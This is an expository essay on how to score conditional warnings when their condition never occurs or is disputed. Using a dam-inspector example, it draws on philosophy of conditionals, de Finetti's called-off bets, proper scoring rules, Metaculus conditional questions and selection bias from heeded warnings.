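# Scoring conditional warnings when the condition never occurs or is disputed

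## What does a conditional warning claim, and what would show it wrong?

A conditional warning is a statement that some harm will follow, or will probably follow, if a stated condition comes about. Doctors, engineers and economists often issue such warnings, usually hoping that someone will do something about the condition. For example, an inspector examines an old dam in the autumn and reports that it will probably fail if the owner does not repair it by spring. The condition, or antecedent (X), is that the dam is still unrepaired when spring arrives. The harm, or consequent (C), is that the dam fails.

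People usually judge a forecaster by comparing her forecast with what happened. With a conditional warning, the condition and the predicted event can each occur or not, so there are four possible outcomes for the spring.

| | Dam fails (C) | Dam stands (not C) |
|---|---|---|
| Owner leaves it unrepaired (X) | Counts for the warning | Counts against the warning |
| Owner repairs it (not X) | No test | No test |

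Only the top row tests the warning. People would expect a repaired dam to stand whether or not the inspector was right. If a repaired dam fails, that doesn't show the warning was wrong, because she made no statement about repaired dams. She may, however, have let people assume that a repair would prevent a collapse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) describes a speaker who knows that a sports match is off because every player has flu, and who says "If it rains, the match will be cancelled". The speaker believes this but misleads listeners by implying that the cancellation depends on rain. An inspector who expects the dam to fail whether or not the owner repairs it would mislead him in the same way. A collapse after the repair would expose the misleading implication without showing that the warning was wrong.

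Even the top row is less decisive than it looks, because of the word "probably". If the inspector had said the dam would definitely fail, an unrepaired dam still standing in June would prove her wrong. Since she said "probably", it is only evidence against her warning, and the strength of that evidence depends on the probability she meant. Suppose she meant 80%.

### Trouble with the condition

The owner may repair the dam in February, perhaps because of the warning. Then X, the warning's condition, never occurs, so the warning is void and gets no score.

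He may also do only half the job, sealing the leaking foundation but leaving the cracked spillway. Or he may repair nothing but keep the reservoir three metres low all spring, when the inspector had assumed it would be full. In that case the condition is met as worded, but the situation she had in mind never arose. Most warnings carry an unstated proviso that other things stay as assumed, which philosophers call a ceteris paribus clause. The proviso is logically sound because adding a detail to the condition can reverse the prediction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, you can be nearly sure that a match will light if you strike it, and nearly sure that it won't if you dip it in water first. But some detail always differs from what the warner assumed, so she can easily use the proviso to excuse a failed warning.

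The parties may also disagree about whether X occurred. Suppose the owner's crew did some grouting in January, which may or may not count as a repair. If the dam stands, the inspector benefits from calling the grouting a repair, because her warning is then void rather than mistaken. If the dam fails, she benefits from calling it cosmetic. Her critics have the opposite interests in both cases. A scorekeeper may annul the question, leaving it unscored, if nobody can settle the dispute or if "repair" never had a definite enough meaning. Void and annulled warnings are both left blank in the record, the first because the dam was repaired and the second because the question was faulty.

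### Three readings of "if"

What the inspector has claimed about the bottom row of the table depends on what "if" means, and philosophers do not agree on that.

Logic textbooks use the material conditional, which makes "If X, then C" false only when X is true and C is false. On this reading, the inspector's warning becomes true once the owner repairs the dam, whatever state the dam had been in. So does a prediction that the dam would float away if it weren't repaired. The reading also makes a warning more probable as its condition becomes less likely, if nothing else changes, because the probability of a material conditional is the chance that X does not happen plus the chance that X and C both happen. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, travellers put the chance of snow at 0.5 and the chance that snow would make the road impassable at 0.2. The material conditional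 "if it snows, the road will be impassable" then has probability 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. If the chance of snow drops to 0.25, that probability rises to 0.8.

Frank Jackson's *On Assertion and Indicative Conditionals* (1979) gives an example of a conditional about a catastrophe that anyone would confidently assert: if the sun vanishes ten minutes from now, the earth will go dark about eight minutes later. Read as a material conditional, this is almost certainly true because the sun almost certainly won't vanish, but nobody believes it for that reason.

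The material reading has defenders, including the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who imagines an accident at a nuclear plant where one detector feeds several warning lights. If the detector works, every light is red when the core is overheating and green when it isn't; if the detector is broken, each light is red or green at random. One engineer sees only a red light and reports that if the detector is working, the core is overheating. Another sees only a green light and reports that if the detector is working, the core is not overheating. A controller who trusts both engineers cannot suppose that the detector works and then believe both of them about the core. But she can accept both reports as material conditionals, which together entail that the detector is broken. Competent people can therefore issue opposing conditional warnings without either having made a mistake.

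On another reading, the inspector expresses a conditional probability, P(C|X), the probability that the dam fails, supposing it goes unrepaired. It equals P(X and C) / P(X), provided P(X) is not zero. Say she thinks it 40% likely that the dam goes unrepaired and fails, 10% likely that it goes unrepaired and stands, and 50% likely that the owner repairs it. Then P(C|X) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If she hears that the owner has hired a contractor, and cuts the 40% to 4% and the 10% to 1%, P(C|X) is still 0.8. This stability suits a warning, because its content should not depend on whether anyone is likely to heed it.

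The philosopher David Lewis proved in 1976 that no proposition has a probability equal to the conditional probability in every possible state of belief. So if the inspector's 80% is a conditional probability, it is not the probability that some ordinary statement is true, and after a repair there may be no fact about whether the warning was true for a scorekeeper to check. Ernest Adams had already remarked in *Logic of Conditionals* (1965) that "true" has no clear ordinary sense for conditionals whose antecedents prove false.

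People turn to the counterfactual reading after the event, saying that if the owner had not repaired the dam, it would have failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how easily this shift happens. Someone outside a building warns a companion that they will get hurt if they go in. The companion stays out, the roof collapses, and the speaker switches to "if you had gone in" and adds "I told you so". Edgington's *Counterfactuals* (2008) treats both forms using an account of supposing, and cites P. F. Strawson's view that the least attractive option is to say that "if" changes its meaning between them. Read as a counterfactual, a warning can be right or wrong even after a repair, and someone might still find evidence for it by opening up the old foundation and seeing that it is rotten.

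It is harder to say exactly what makes a counterfactual true. Robert Stalnaker's well-known answer is that a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the possible world that differs least from the actual one while making the antecedent true. But the smallest departure may not be a typical one. Suppose you pick one straw at random from 100, of which 90 are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. The probability that the straw is under 15 cm if it is over 10 cm should be one in ten, since only one of the ten longer straws is under 15 cm. Stalnaker's rule seems to give 91%, because whenever the straw is a 10 cm one, the most similar longer straw is the 11 cm one. Someone judging the inspector after a repair could make the same mistake by picturing the mildest spring in which the owner did nothing.

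For scoring, it seems best to say that the inspector committed herself to a conditional probability in the autumn, although she and the owner will argue about the counterfactual in June.

### Bets that are off

The idea that a false antecedent cancels the question appears in a footnote to the philosopher Frank Ramsey's 1929 manuscript *General Propositions and Causality*. He considered two people arguing over "If p, will q?" while both doubt p. In effect, they suppose p and work out how strongly they would then believe q. If p turns out false, Ramsey wrote, their degrees of belief are "rendered void". *Ramsey's Lost Counterfactual* identifies this footnote as the inspiration for all the later "Ramsey tests", which assess a conditional by supposing its antecedent.

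The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had reached a similar view slightly earlier by considering bets. Baratgin (2021), in *Discovering Early de Finetti’s Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, traces it to a typescript dated 16 September 1928. Suppose a man bets that if he throws a coin it will show heads, and then does not throw it. De Finetti observed that the man cannot claim to have won, even though his statement is true as a material conditional. In lectures at Trieste in 1932, de Finetti instead used the example of a bet on team A in a football match, where the parties agree that a draw cancels the bet.

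The fair price of such a bet is the bettor's conditional probability, P(C|X). Suppose a ticket pays 1 euro if the unrepaired dam fails, pays nothing if the unrepaired dam stands, and is refunded if the owner repairs it. Under the inspector's original beliefs, a buyer who pays q gains 1 − q with probability 0.4, loses q with probability 0.1, and otherwise breaks even. The price is fair when 0.4(1 − q) − 0.1q = 0, which gives q = 0.8, the inspector's P(C|X). De Finetti used bets of this kind to derive the formula for conditional probability. If someone quotes prices for a bet on X, a bet on X and C together, and a bet on C that is called off if X doesn't occur, the price for "X and C" must equal the product of the other two. Otherwise, an opponent can choose stakes that guarantee that person a loss.

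In de Finetti's published version, as Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2020) set it out in *De Finettian Logics of Indicative Conditionals*, "if A then C" is true when both parts are true, false when A is true and C is false, and null when A is false. Logicians often write null as ½, but this does not mean that a voided warning is half right. Politzer, Over and Baratgin (2010), in *Betting on conditionals*, stress that a conditional is void when the antecedent is known to be false, and that void is neither an unknown result nor something between winning and losing. *On Trivalent Logics, Compound Conditionals, and Probabilistic Deduction Theorems* (2023) questions what ½ could mean for somebody making an assertion and replaces it with P(C|A), which amounts to refunding the bet at its fair price. Égré and colleagues distinguish truth from assertability. For them, a conditional's assertability is the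 probability that it is true, given that it is either true or false. For a simple conditional, this is also P(C|A).

De Finetti's account has a consequence that sounds strange for warnings. If someone says that pressing a button will cause an explosion, and nobody presses it, the remark was not true, and nobody should fault the speaker for that.

Michael Dummett, a British philosopher of language, thought that assertions differ from bets here. A bet has three possible results because money can go to one party, to the other, or to neither. An assertion carries no prize, so the speaker risks only being wrong, and her assertion stands unless events prove her wrong. In his view, calling a conditional assertion "void" instead of "true" when the condition never occurs changes nothing. The speaker still counts as right, so her assertion is equivalent to the material conditional, which is false only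 if the condition occurs and the predicted result does not.

Dummett's objection loses most of its force against people who warn for a living, because they gain more from being right than from merely not being wrong. If an unrepaired dam bursts in April, the inspector who foresaw it gains clients and a better hearing next time. If the unrepaired dam is still standing, her reputation suffers. If the owner repairs it in February, she has earned neither credit nor blame. Her reputation therefore works like the stake in a bet. The objection keeps some force because the two sides of a bet agree beforehand on when it is void, and no such agreement covers a reputation, so the inspector can list the repaired dam among her successes while a rival lists it among her false alarms.

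A void warning also gave the owner who believed it a reason to act, which a void bet does not do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about reasoning from a premise. Someone who reasons from life on Mars to water on Mars, and from there to a further conclusion, must have put forward the claim about water in some way, so that step "cannot simply be void".

### How people judge a bet whose condition fails

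Politzer and colleagues tested whether ordinary people think as de Finetti did. They recruited 178 French speakers in a public library, split them into six groups, and showed them a picture of seven chips. Four were square (three black, one white) and three were round (two black, one white). Two groups read the sentence "If the chip is square then it is black", about a chip drawn at random. The other four read that Mary bets Peter one euro on the same thing.

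One group read the sentence and gave the chance that it is true, while the other read the bet and gave the chance that Mary wins. In the sentence group, 69% answered 3/4, the conditional probability, as did 61% of the bet group. Another 14% and 17%, respectively, answered 3/7, the share of chips that are both square and black. Only 2% of each group answered 6/7, which would be the probability if the sentence were a material conditional.

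The researchers then asked four of the groups to suppose that the chip was round, once black and once white. Two groups could choose "neither true nor false" or "the bet is called off"; the other two had only two options, though some people wrote in a third. These are the shares who answered the same way both times (a few gave mixed answers):

| Verdict on a round chip | Sentence, three options | Bet, three options | Sentence, two options | Bet, two options |
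|---|---|---|---|---|
| True / Mary wins | 7% | 7% | 37% | 13% |
| False / Mary loses | 28% | 10% | 47% | 40% |
| Neither / bet off | 52% | 79% | 13% (written in) | 27% (written in) |

When the condition fails, most people judge a conditional void if they are offered that answer, and they do so more readily for a bet than for a statement. Without that option they lean towards "false", whereas the material reading makes the conditional true. Their answer is also awkward for Dummett's idea that a speaker counts as right if events have not refuted them. Politzer and colleagues suggest that a cancelled bet feels like a loss because Mary had the better side of it. Her expected gain was 3/7 − 1/7 of a euro, about 29 cents, and she lost the chance of it when a round chip cancelled the bet.

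Another group was asked to suppose only that the chip was black. Two of the five black chips are round and would cancel the bet, and no black chip can make Mary lose. Yet 59% put her chance of losing at 2/5, counting cancelled bets as losses. Their position was close to that of someone who hears what happened to a dam but not whether anyone repaired it. The evidence is weak because the group had only about thirty people, but it suggests that people may judge a warning wrong when its condition never occurred.

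A repeat with 234 psychology undergraduates found the same trends. Fewer of the students gave the conditional probability for the sentence (about half, against roughly 70% in the library), but the two groups' answers about the bet did not differ, which modestly supports phrasing warnings as bets. Chips are a simple case, however, because nobody can change a chip's shape to avoid losing a bet, whereas a dam's owner has nearly that kind of control over the dam.

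### Putting a score on "probably"

The inspector's 80% could be either of two probabilities. The evidential probability, P(C|X), is how likely the dam is to fail once we learn it went unrepaired. It includes anything else we can infer from that fact, for instance that the owner is broke and has neglected the drains too. The causal probability, P(C|do X), is how likely the dam is to fail if it goes unrepaired, regardless of the reasons for or against repairing it. The odds on a bet that is called off if the dam is repaired reflect the evidential probability, but an owner deciding whether to pay for repairs needs the causal one.

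A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. It is proper if a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what she believes. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the harm happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the unrepaired dam fails, the inspector's 80% warning scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04; if it stands, the warning scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. If she believes the 80%, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she inflated the warning to 100%, her expected score would be 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which is worse.

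Squaring the gap between p and o keeps the rule from rewarding exaggeration. If the penalty were the plain gap, her honest 80% would have an expected penalty of 0.32, while a claim of certainty would have an expected penalty of only 0.2.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened, and higher is better. At 80% she gets ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 if the unrepaired dam fails and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 if it stands. This rule is also proper, but it penalizes false certainty much more heavily. An inspector who declares failure certain scores minus infinity if the unrepaired dam stands, whereas the Brier penalty is at most 1. Both formulas need an outcome under X, and there is none if the dam is repaired. The simplest response is the called-off score, which cancels the entry.

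## What score should a warning get if its condition never occurs?

Once the owner has repaired the dam, a scorekeeper can leave the inspector's warning unscored or count it as true because its condition was false. If he asked the inspector in the autumn how likely the repair was, he can also score that answer.

### Leaving the warning unscored

The called-off Brier score gives the inspector a penalty of (c − q)² if X occurs and no penalty if it doesn't, where q is her stated probability and c is the outcome (1 or 0). De Finetti proposed this score alongside his called-off bets. According to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, he worried that someone quoting prices for a bet might adjust them to suit the opponent's opinions, which can't happen with a score because there is no opponent.

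Let p be what the inspector really believes, her P(C|X). Her expected loss is

P(X) × [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

because she pays only if X occurs, and in that case she expects the harm with probability p. The bracket multiplies out to p − 2pq + q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Her expected loss is therefore

P(X)(q − p)² + P(X)p(1 − p).

Her report does not affect the second term. The first term is never negative and is zero only when q = p. So her best report is P(C|X), and any other report raises her average penalty by P(X)(q − p)². As *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) notes, the result holds for any strictly proper score, meaning one under which only the honest report is best.

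The called-off score can also expose a warner whose numbers do not fit together. Suppose she puts X at 50%, "X and C" at 20%, and C given X at 80%. The middle figure should be 40%. If we add up her squared losses on the three statements, she would have done better by saying 44%, 30.8% and 70%, whatever happened:

| | Total loss at 50%, 20%, 80% | Total loss at 44%, 30.8%, 70% |
|---|---|---|
| X and C | 0.930 | 0.882 |
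| X without C | 0.930 | 0.898 |
| No X | 0.290 | 0.288 |

De Finetti showed that statements can be improved in this way exactly when an opponent could exploit them with a set of bets.

Cancelled warnings should be left out of a warner's average Brier loss, because counting them as zero gives them the same score as perfect forecasts. Suppose a warner issues 50 warnings at 90%, only one condition occurs, and the harm does not follow. Her loss on that warning is 0.81. If the other 49 count as zero, her average loss is 0.016, which is close to a perfect score. Her average should be 0.81, based on the one warning whose condition occurred.

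### Dire warnings are cheap when the condition is unlikely

The weakness of the called-off score is the P(X) at the front of the formula. Suppose the owner has signed a contract for the repair, and everyone puts the chance that the dam goes unrepaired at 2%. An inspector who believes the unrepaired dam has a 50% chance of failing, but says 90%, pays an average of

0.02 × (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.0032.

She would face the same expected penalty for saying 56% when she believed 50% on a question certain to be scored. Almost any outside reason to exaggerate, such as wanting the contractor to hurry, would outweigh it. The expected penalty for a critic who believes 50% and says 10% is reduced by the same factor, so the score does just as little to discourage false reassurance.

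Changing the formula helps only with claims of certainty. Under the logarithmic score, saying 90% while believing 50% adds about 0.51 to the expected penalty if the question is sure to be scored, but only about 0.01 if P(X) is 0.02. Claiming certainty without believing it makes the expected penalty infinite, however unlikely X is.

A longer record doesn't help much either. If the inspector issues 50 independent warnings of this kind, there is still a 36% chance that none of their conditions ever occurs.

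The proof above also assumed that P(X) is fixed, but people often act on forecasts, which can change it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict. He announces a terrible jam there, so all the drivers take Route B. He earns a good score for his accurate forecast of Route B, and nobody checks his forecast for Route A.

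Boeken and colleagues give a numerical example of a similar case, adapted from Othman and Sandholm. A decision-maker chooses whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of some result. The true chances are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster reports both honestly, she takes the 50% action and his expected Brier loss is 0.25. If he says that the 50% action has only a 20% chance, she takes the other one, and his expected loss falls to about 0.19, because a 25% event is easier to forecast than a 50% one. His false forecast is never scored, because she doesn't take the action it was about. Boeken and colleagues also prove more generally that if a forecast can influence the condition in arbitrary ways, ordinary proper scores can reward false forecasts even on the branch that occurs.

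The dam's inspector faces this temptation. She expects a loss of 0.16 if she honestly says 80% and the owner does nothing, but she loses nothing if she says 99% and frightens him into a repair.

One remedy is inverse-probability weighting, which here means dividing the score by the probability that X would occur. If that probability is 2%, a warning whose condition occurs counts fifty times, and the average penalty for saying 90% while believing 50% goes back up to 0.16. Boeken and colleagues, who credit the method to Chen and co-authors, prove that it restores the incentive to be honest, provided every condition keeps some chance of occurring whatever the forecaster says. But the scorekeeper must know that chance or have an unbiased estimate of it, and Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether such an estimate exists. The weighting also makes forecasters' records very volatile, because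 the penalty for a single warning could now reach 50 points instead of 1.

### Counting the warning as true

A scorekeeper who reads "if" as the material conditional can score a warning even when its condition never occurs, because the warning then counts as true. The warning's probability is 1 − P(X)(1 − p), where P(X) is the probability of the condition and p is the probability of the predicted outcome given the condition.

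When P(X) is 0.02, a critic who puts the chance of C given X at 50% should give the material conditional a probability of 1 − 0.02 × 0.5 = 99%. A warner who puts that chance at 90% should give it 1 − 0.02 × 0.1 = 99.8%. Their disagreement shrinks from 40 percentage points to 0.8. If X does not occur, the scorekeeper marks the conditional true, and the Brier loss is 0.0001 for the critic and 0.000004 for the warner. Both scores are nearly perfect, and the warner's is slightly better even though her warning was never tested. Even someone who thinks the harm impossible would give the conditional 98% and lose only 0.0004.

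The incentive to be honest gets weaker too. The gap between a false report and an honest one shrinks from q − p to P(X)(q − p), and squaring it gives an average cost of P(X)²(q − p)². For someone who believes 50% and says 90%, the two methods compare as follows:

| P(X) | Average cost if a void warning gets no score | Average cost if a void warning counts as true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
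| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.0016 |
| 0.02 | 0.0032 | 0.000064 |

Counting void warnings as false, as many people in the chip experiment did with cancelled bets, would be no improvement. The scorekeeper would then be scoring the probability that X and C both happen, which is 1% for the critic and 1.8% for the warner. The gap between them is the same as before, and a false report would lower the expected score by the same amount.

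I would therefore rule out material scoring for warnings with unlikely conditions.

### Asking about the condition as well

The remaining possibility is to have the warner give probabilities for all three outcomes: X with C, X without C, and no X. If a is her stated probability for X, and q is her stated probability for C given X, the three probabilities are aq, a(1 − q) and 1 − a. The logarithmic score is then:

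- X and C: ln(aq) = ln a + ln q
- X without C: ln(a(1 − q)) = ln a + ln(1 − q)
- No X: ln(1 − a)

In every row, the total is the ordinary logarithmic score for a forecast of the antecedent X (the part containing a) plus the called-off logarithmic score for the warning (the part containing q). The called-off score is zero if X does not occur.

The Brier score does not split like this. Suppose two inspectors both put the chance of no repair at 50%, but one says an unrepaired dam has an 80% chance of failing and the other says 50%. The owner repairs it. The three possible outcomes were repair, failure without repair, and no failure without repair. Using half the sum of the squared gaps between forecast and result, the more worried inspector gets a penalty of 0.21 and the other gets 0.1875. The penalties differ only because of what the inspectors said about an unrepaired dam. Under the logarithmic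 score, both get ln 0.5. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, finds the same fault in football forecasts. When Brazil wins, someone who gave 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss gets a better Brier score than someone who gave 55%, 45% and 0%. MacKay thinks it unfair to score the probabilities of things that did not happen.

A scorekeeper who dislikes infinite penalties can still use a score that splits into separate parts. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) shows how to build a proper score by adding proper scores for separate variables, including conditional ones. For example, the scorekeeper could add a Brier score for the condition X to the called-off Brier score.

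The split also helps when different people know about different things. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes a scheme in which anyone can change the current estimate if they pay the previous person according to that person's report. If the scheme uses the logarithmic score, a bet on C given X does not change the estimate for X. Hanson proves that, with three or more outcomes, no other rule has this property. An engineer who knows about foundations can then correct the estimate for an unrepaired dam without changing the estimate of what the owner will do.

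Here is an example. A warner puts the chance of X at 50% and the chance of C given X at 90%. A critic says 10% and 50%. Over the three outcomes, the warner has given 45%, 5% and 50%, and the critic 5%, 5% and 90%. Higher scores are better:

| | Warner: score for X | Warner: score for the warning | Warner: total | Critic: score for X | Critic: score for the warning | Critic: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
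| X and C | −0.69 | −0.11 | −0.80 | −2.30 | −0.69 | −3.00 |
| X without C | −0.69 | −2.30 | −3.00 | −2.30 | −0.69 | −3.00 |
| No X | −0.69 | void | −0.69 | −0.11 | void | −0.11 |

If X does not occur, the critic is 0.59 ahead. A warner who talks as though the condition were likely can frighten people just as much as one who exaggerates the harm. The called-off score alone never penalizes her for this, but the three-outcome score does. It would have added no extra penalty if she had said "this probably won't happen, but if it does, expect the worst".

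The critic's lead comes entirely from the forecast of X, though, so it isn't evidence about the danger. In the middle row, the totals are tied even though the warner did much better on whether X would occur and the critic did much better on what would follow. That is a good reason to publish the two parts separately.

Asking about X does not strengthen the incentive to be honest about C given X, which still shrinks as P(X) falls. It also requires the warner to state a probability for X, which most warnings leave out. A scorekeeper who tries to infer it afterwards from her tone is likely to start an argument. And if the owner made the repair because she warned him, scoring her on X penalizes her for persuading him.

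### Conditional pairs on Metaculus

The forecasting website Metaculus (2023) introduced conditional pairs in February 2023. Each pair links a "parent" question, which supplies the condition, to a "child" question, which supplies the outcome. Forecasters give one probability for the child if the parent resolves Yes and another if it resolves No. An early pair asked whether Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion by 2025, depending on whether Microsoft's Bing reached 5% of the search market by March 2024. The community forecast was 56% if Bing reached that share and 44% if it did not.

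Metaculus scores only the branch that matches what happened to the parent. If Bing fell short and Alphabet's value did drop below the line, the 44% would be scored like any ordinary forecast and the 56% would get nothing. Metaculus marks the unused branch "annulled", a label it also gives to badly posed questions. (A conditional prediction market gets the same effect by refunding trades.)

One of the two conditions in a pair of forecasts always occurs, so the forecaster rarely goes unscored, but for a warning the scored forecast may be the less interesting one. A pair would require the dam inspector to say how likely a repaired dam is to fail, which would stop her from implying that a repair makes the dam safe when she doesn't believe it. If she says 3% and the repaired dam stands, she gets an excellent score. That score reflects what she knows about repaired dams and doesn't support her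 80% forecast for an unrepaired dam.

The site's scores also have a different zero point from the Brier loss. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that its Baseline score rescales the logarithmic score so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. On that scale, the community's 44% would have earned about −18 if Alphabet's value had fallen. An honest forecaster who believes 80% expects +28. If her forecast could prevent the condition, she would lose those expected points, whereas under the Brier loss she would avoid an expected loss of 0.16. The choice of zero makes no difference while P(X) is fixed, but once a warner can influence X, it determines whether she gains or loses by making her own warning void.

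For tournaments, Metaculus now adds up Peer scores, which compare each forecaster's logarithmic score with everyone else's on the same question. The average Peer score is always zero, so a void branch has the same effect on a forecaster's total as an average performance. Metaculus also restricts yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which prevents infinite penalties. A warner who is certain of catastrophe can therefore forecast 99.9% and risk a large but finite penalty. If the condition is unlikely, the expected penalty is small.

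Metaculus ran the *Conditional Cup*, a tournament devoted to these questions, from 18 October 2023 to 31 December 2024, with one new conditional question a week and about 60 planned in all. Entrants forecast both branches, so someone who answered every question would have made about 120 forecasts, at least half of which had to be void. Metaculus does not seem to have published how many branches it scored or an analysis of their accuracy, so we can learn about the design from the Cup but little about people's skill at conditional forecasting.

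Metaculus also promised to recognize a single "champion of conditional forecasting". MacKay, whose mathematics department runs World Cup prediction tournaments, points out that a winner-takes-all prize removes the incentive for honest forecasts that a proper score creates. Someone in second or third place near the end does best by gambling on bolder forecasts than they believe. When MacKay was leading one tournament with a few games left, he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated.

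### The 2020 election forecasts

One conditional tournament with published results concerned the 2020 US presidential election. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Hypermind to collect the predictions. Between August and November 2020, forecasters predicted five national indicators for the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, once assuming that Donald Trump would win and once assuming that he would not, for a total of 20 forecasts. Trump lost, which voided ten of them, and five of the other ten came due at the end of 2022.

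An Open Philanthropy employee reported on those five in *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts*. In the table below, spreading probability evenly over the allowed range would score zero, and higher scores are better. The last column gives the gap between the two branches' average forecasts as a share of that range, and is positive where the forecast was higher under Trump.

| Indicator for 2022 | Score of the live branch | Gap between branches |
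|---|---|---|
| COVID deaths | minus infinity | 8.8% |
| World Happiness Report rank | −1.05 | 1.6% |
| Employment-to-population ratio | −2.38 | −0.8% |
| S&P 500 | 2.88 | 7.5% |
| GDP | 1.44 | −0.3% |

Only the S&P 500 and GDP forecasts beat chance. The infinite penalty arose because the combined forecast gave zero probability to the actual number of COVID deaths, about 750,000. Forecasters had expected 100,000 to 300,000. We can't learn much about conditional forecasting in general from five outcomes in one country during one turbulent period, particularly since Metaculus's forecasts of COVID deaths from around that time were also far too low.

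Anyone using these forecasts to decide how much the election mattered would look at the gap between the two branches, but no score can test that gap when one branch is void. The report's author suggests comparing the gap with the size of the forecasters' errors. The forecasters expected the US to rank 19.9 in the World Happiness Report under Trump and 18.4 otherwise. It ranked 15th, so they missed by more than twice the gap. For COVID deaths, the miss was about 13 times the gap. The author concludes that differences this small, from forecasts this inaccurate, are more likely to be noise.

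The author also suspects that these were poor questions for the purpose, since a president may have little effect on GDP within two years. Forecasts for other pairs of questions have differed more. When the report was written, Metaculus forecasters gave a 37% chance that the US would restrict computing capacity before 2050 if high-level machine intelligence arrived by 2040, and a 22% chance if it did not.

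amanda@ought, in *Possible Worlds Series*, had listed four similar pairs of questions on Metaculus, two of which depended on the same election. Trump's defeat voided one question in each of those two pairs. In both projects, the forecasts that went unscored were the ones about a second consecutive Trump term, which is where anyone warning against his re-election would have staked their claim.

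## Do heeded warnings make a warner's record look worse than it is?

They often do. A called-off score covers only the warnings whose conditions occurred, so the dam inspector's record covers only the owners who did nothing. Some of them may have done nothing because they could tell their dams were sound. Sound dams are then overrepresented in her record, which makes her warnings look exaggerated.

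### One hundred dams

Suppose the inspector examines 100 unrepaired dams and gives each a 50% chance of failing by spring if the owner leaves it alone. She is right on average, because fifty are weak and have an 80% chance of failing, and the other fifty are sturdy and have a 20% chance. She can't tell them apart, but the owners can, because they have watched the seepage for years. They repair 90% of the weak dams and 20% of the sturdy ones.

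| | Weak dams | Sturdy dams | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number inspected | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Repaired | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Left unrepaired | 5 | 40 | 45 |
| Expected failures among the unrepaired | 4 | 8 | 12 |

If all the owners had ignored her, about 50 of the 100 dams would have failed. But 12 failures among 45 dams is 27%, so a critic would conclude that she had estimated the danger at nearly twice its true level.

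The record can also make the worse forecaster look better. A rival who gave every dam a 27% chance would have an average Brier loss of about 0.20 on the 45 unrepaired dams, compared with her 0.25. If all 100 had gone unrepaired, the rival's loss would have been about 0.30, while hers would still have been 0.25.

The called-off score works as intended here. It rewards the evidential probability, and an owner's decision to leave a dam alone is evidence that the dam is sturdy, so 27% is the right answer. But the inspector's 50% was the causal probability, which doesn't take the owners' reasons into account.

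Counting the heeded warnings as false alarms would be even less fair. If all the repaired dams stand, only 12 of her 100 warnings come true.

The bias can also run the other way if the owners of weak dams are the ones who can't afford repairs. If we swap the two repair rates, 40 weak dams and five sturdy ones go unrepaired, and we would expect 33 of the 45 (73%) to fail. The same inspector would then appear to have understated the risk.

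### Weighting the ignored warnings

Inverse-probability weighting can restore a forecaster's incentive to be honest, and it can also correct this record. A weak dam had a 10% chance of going unrepaired, so each unrepaired weak dam counts ten times. A sturdy dam had an 80% chance, so each unrepaired sturdy dam counts 1.25 times. The five weak dams then count as 50, and so do the 40 sturdy ones. The expected number of failures is 4 × 10 + 8 × 1.25 = 50 out of 100. The weighting also restores the rival's Brier loss to 0.30.

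The corrected figure is noisy because five dams account for half the weight. One extra failure among them changes the figure by ten percentage points. If the dams fail independently, the figure's standard deviation is about 9.5 points, compared with 4 points if all 100 dams had gone unrepaired.

The scorekeeper also has to know what the owners knew. If he knows only that 45% of the dams went unrepaired, he will give every dam the same weight and get 27% again. Among dams that look alike to him, the owner's decision must carry no further information about whether the dam would have failed without repair. Statisticians call this requirement conditional exchangeability. He can be sure of each dam's chance of going unrepaired only if somebody fixed it in advance, such as by lottery.

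Incorrect weights can produce a larger error than using no weights. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, simulated patients whose true Brier loss without treatment was 0.211. Scoring the actual outcomes of all patients, treated or not, without weights gave 0.207. Using weights from a faulty model of who got treated gave 0.221. They also tested a "doubly robust" estimate, which combines the weights with a prediction of each patient's score without treatment. This estimate stays accurate if either the weights or the predictions are right, and it gave 0.212 with the same faulty weights.

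Weighting can't correct the record if the owners repair every weak dam. The record then covers only the 40 sturdy dams, of which eight are expected to fail, and gives no information about the weak ones. Weighting requires every kind of dam to have some chance of going unrepaired, a condition called positivity. Warnings of catastrophe are especially likely to violate this condition because people try hardest to eliminate the worst dangers.

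### When the bias disappears

Now suppose the inspector knows as much as the owners. She gives the weak dams 80% and the sturdy ones 20%, and the owners make the same repairs as before. Four of the five unrepaired dams with an 80% warning should fail, and so should eight of the 40 with a 20% warning. Her record is accurate at both levels without any weighting.

The bias disappears here because heeding depends only on the stated probability, so two dams with the same forecast are equally likely to be repaired, whatever their true condition. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) derive this result for hospital software in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*. If treatment among patients with the same forecast is independent of what would happen without it, then the untreated patients are representative of everyone with that forecast.

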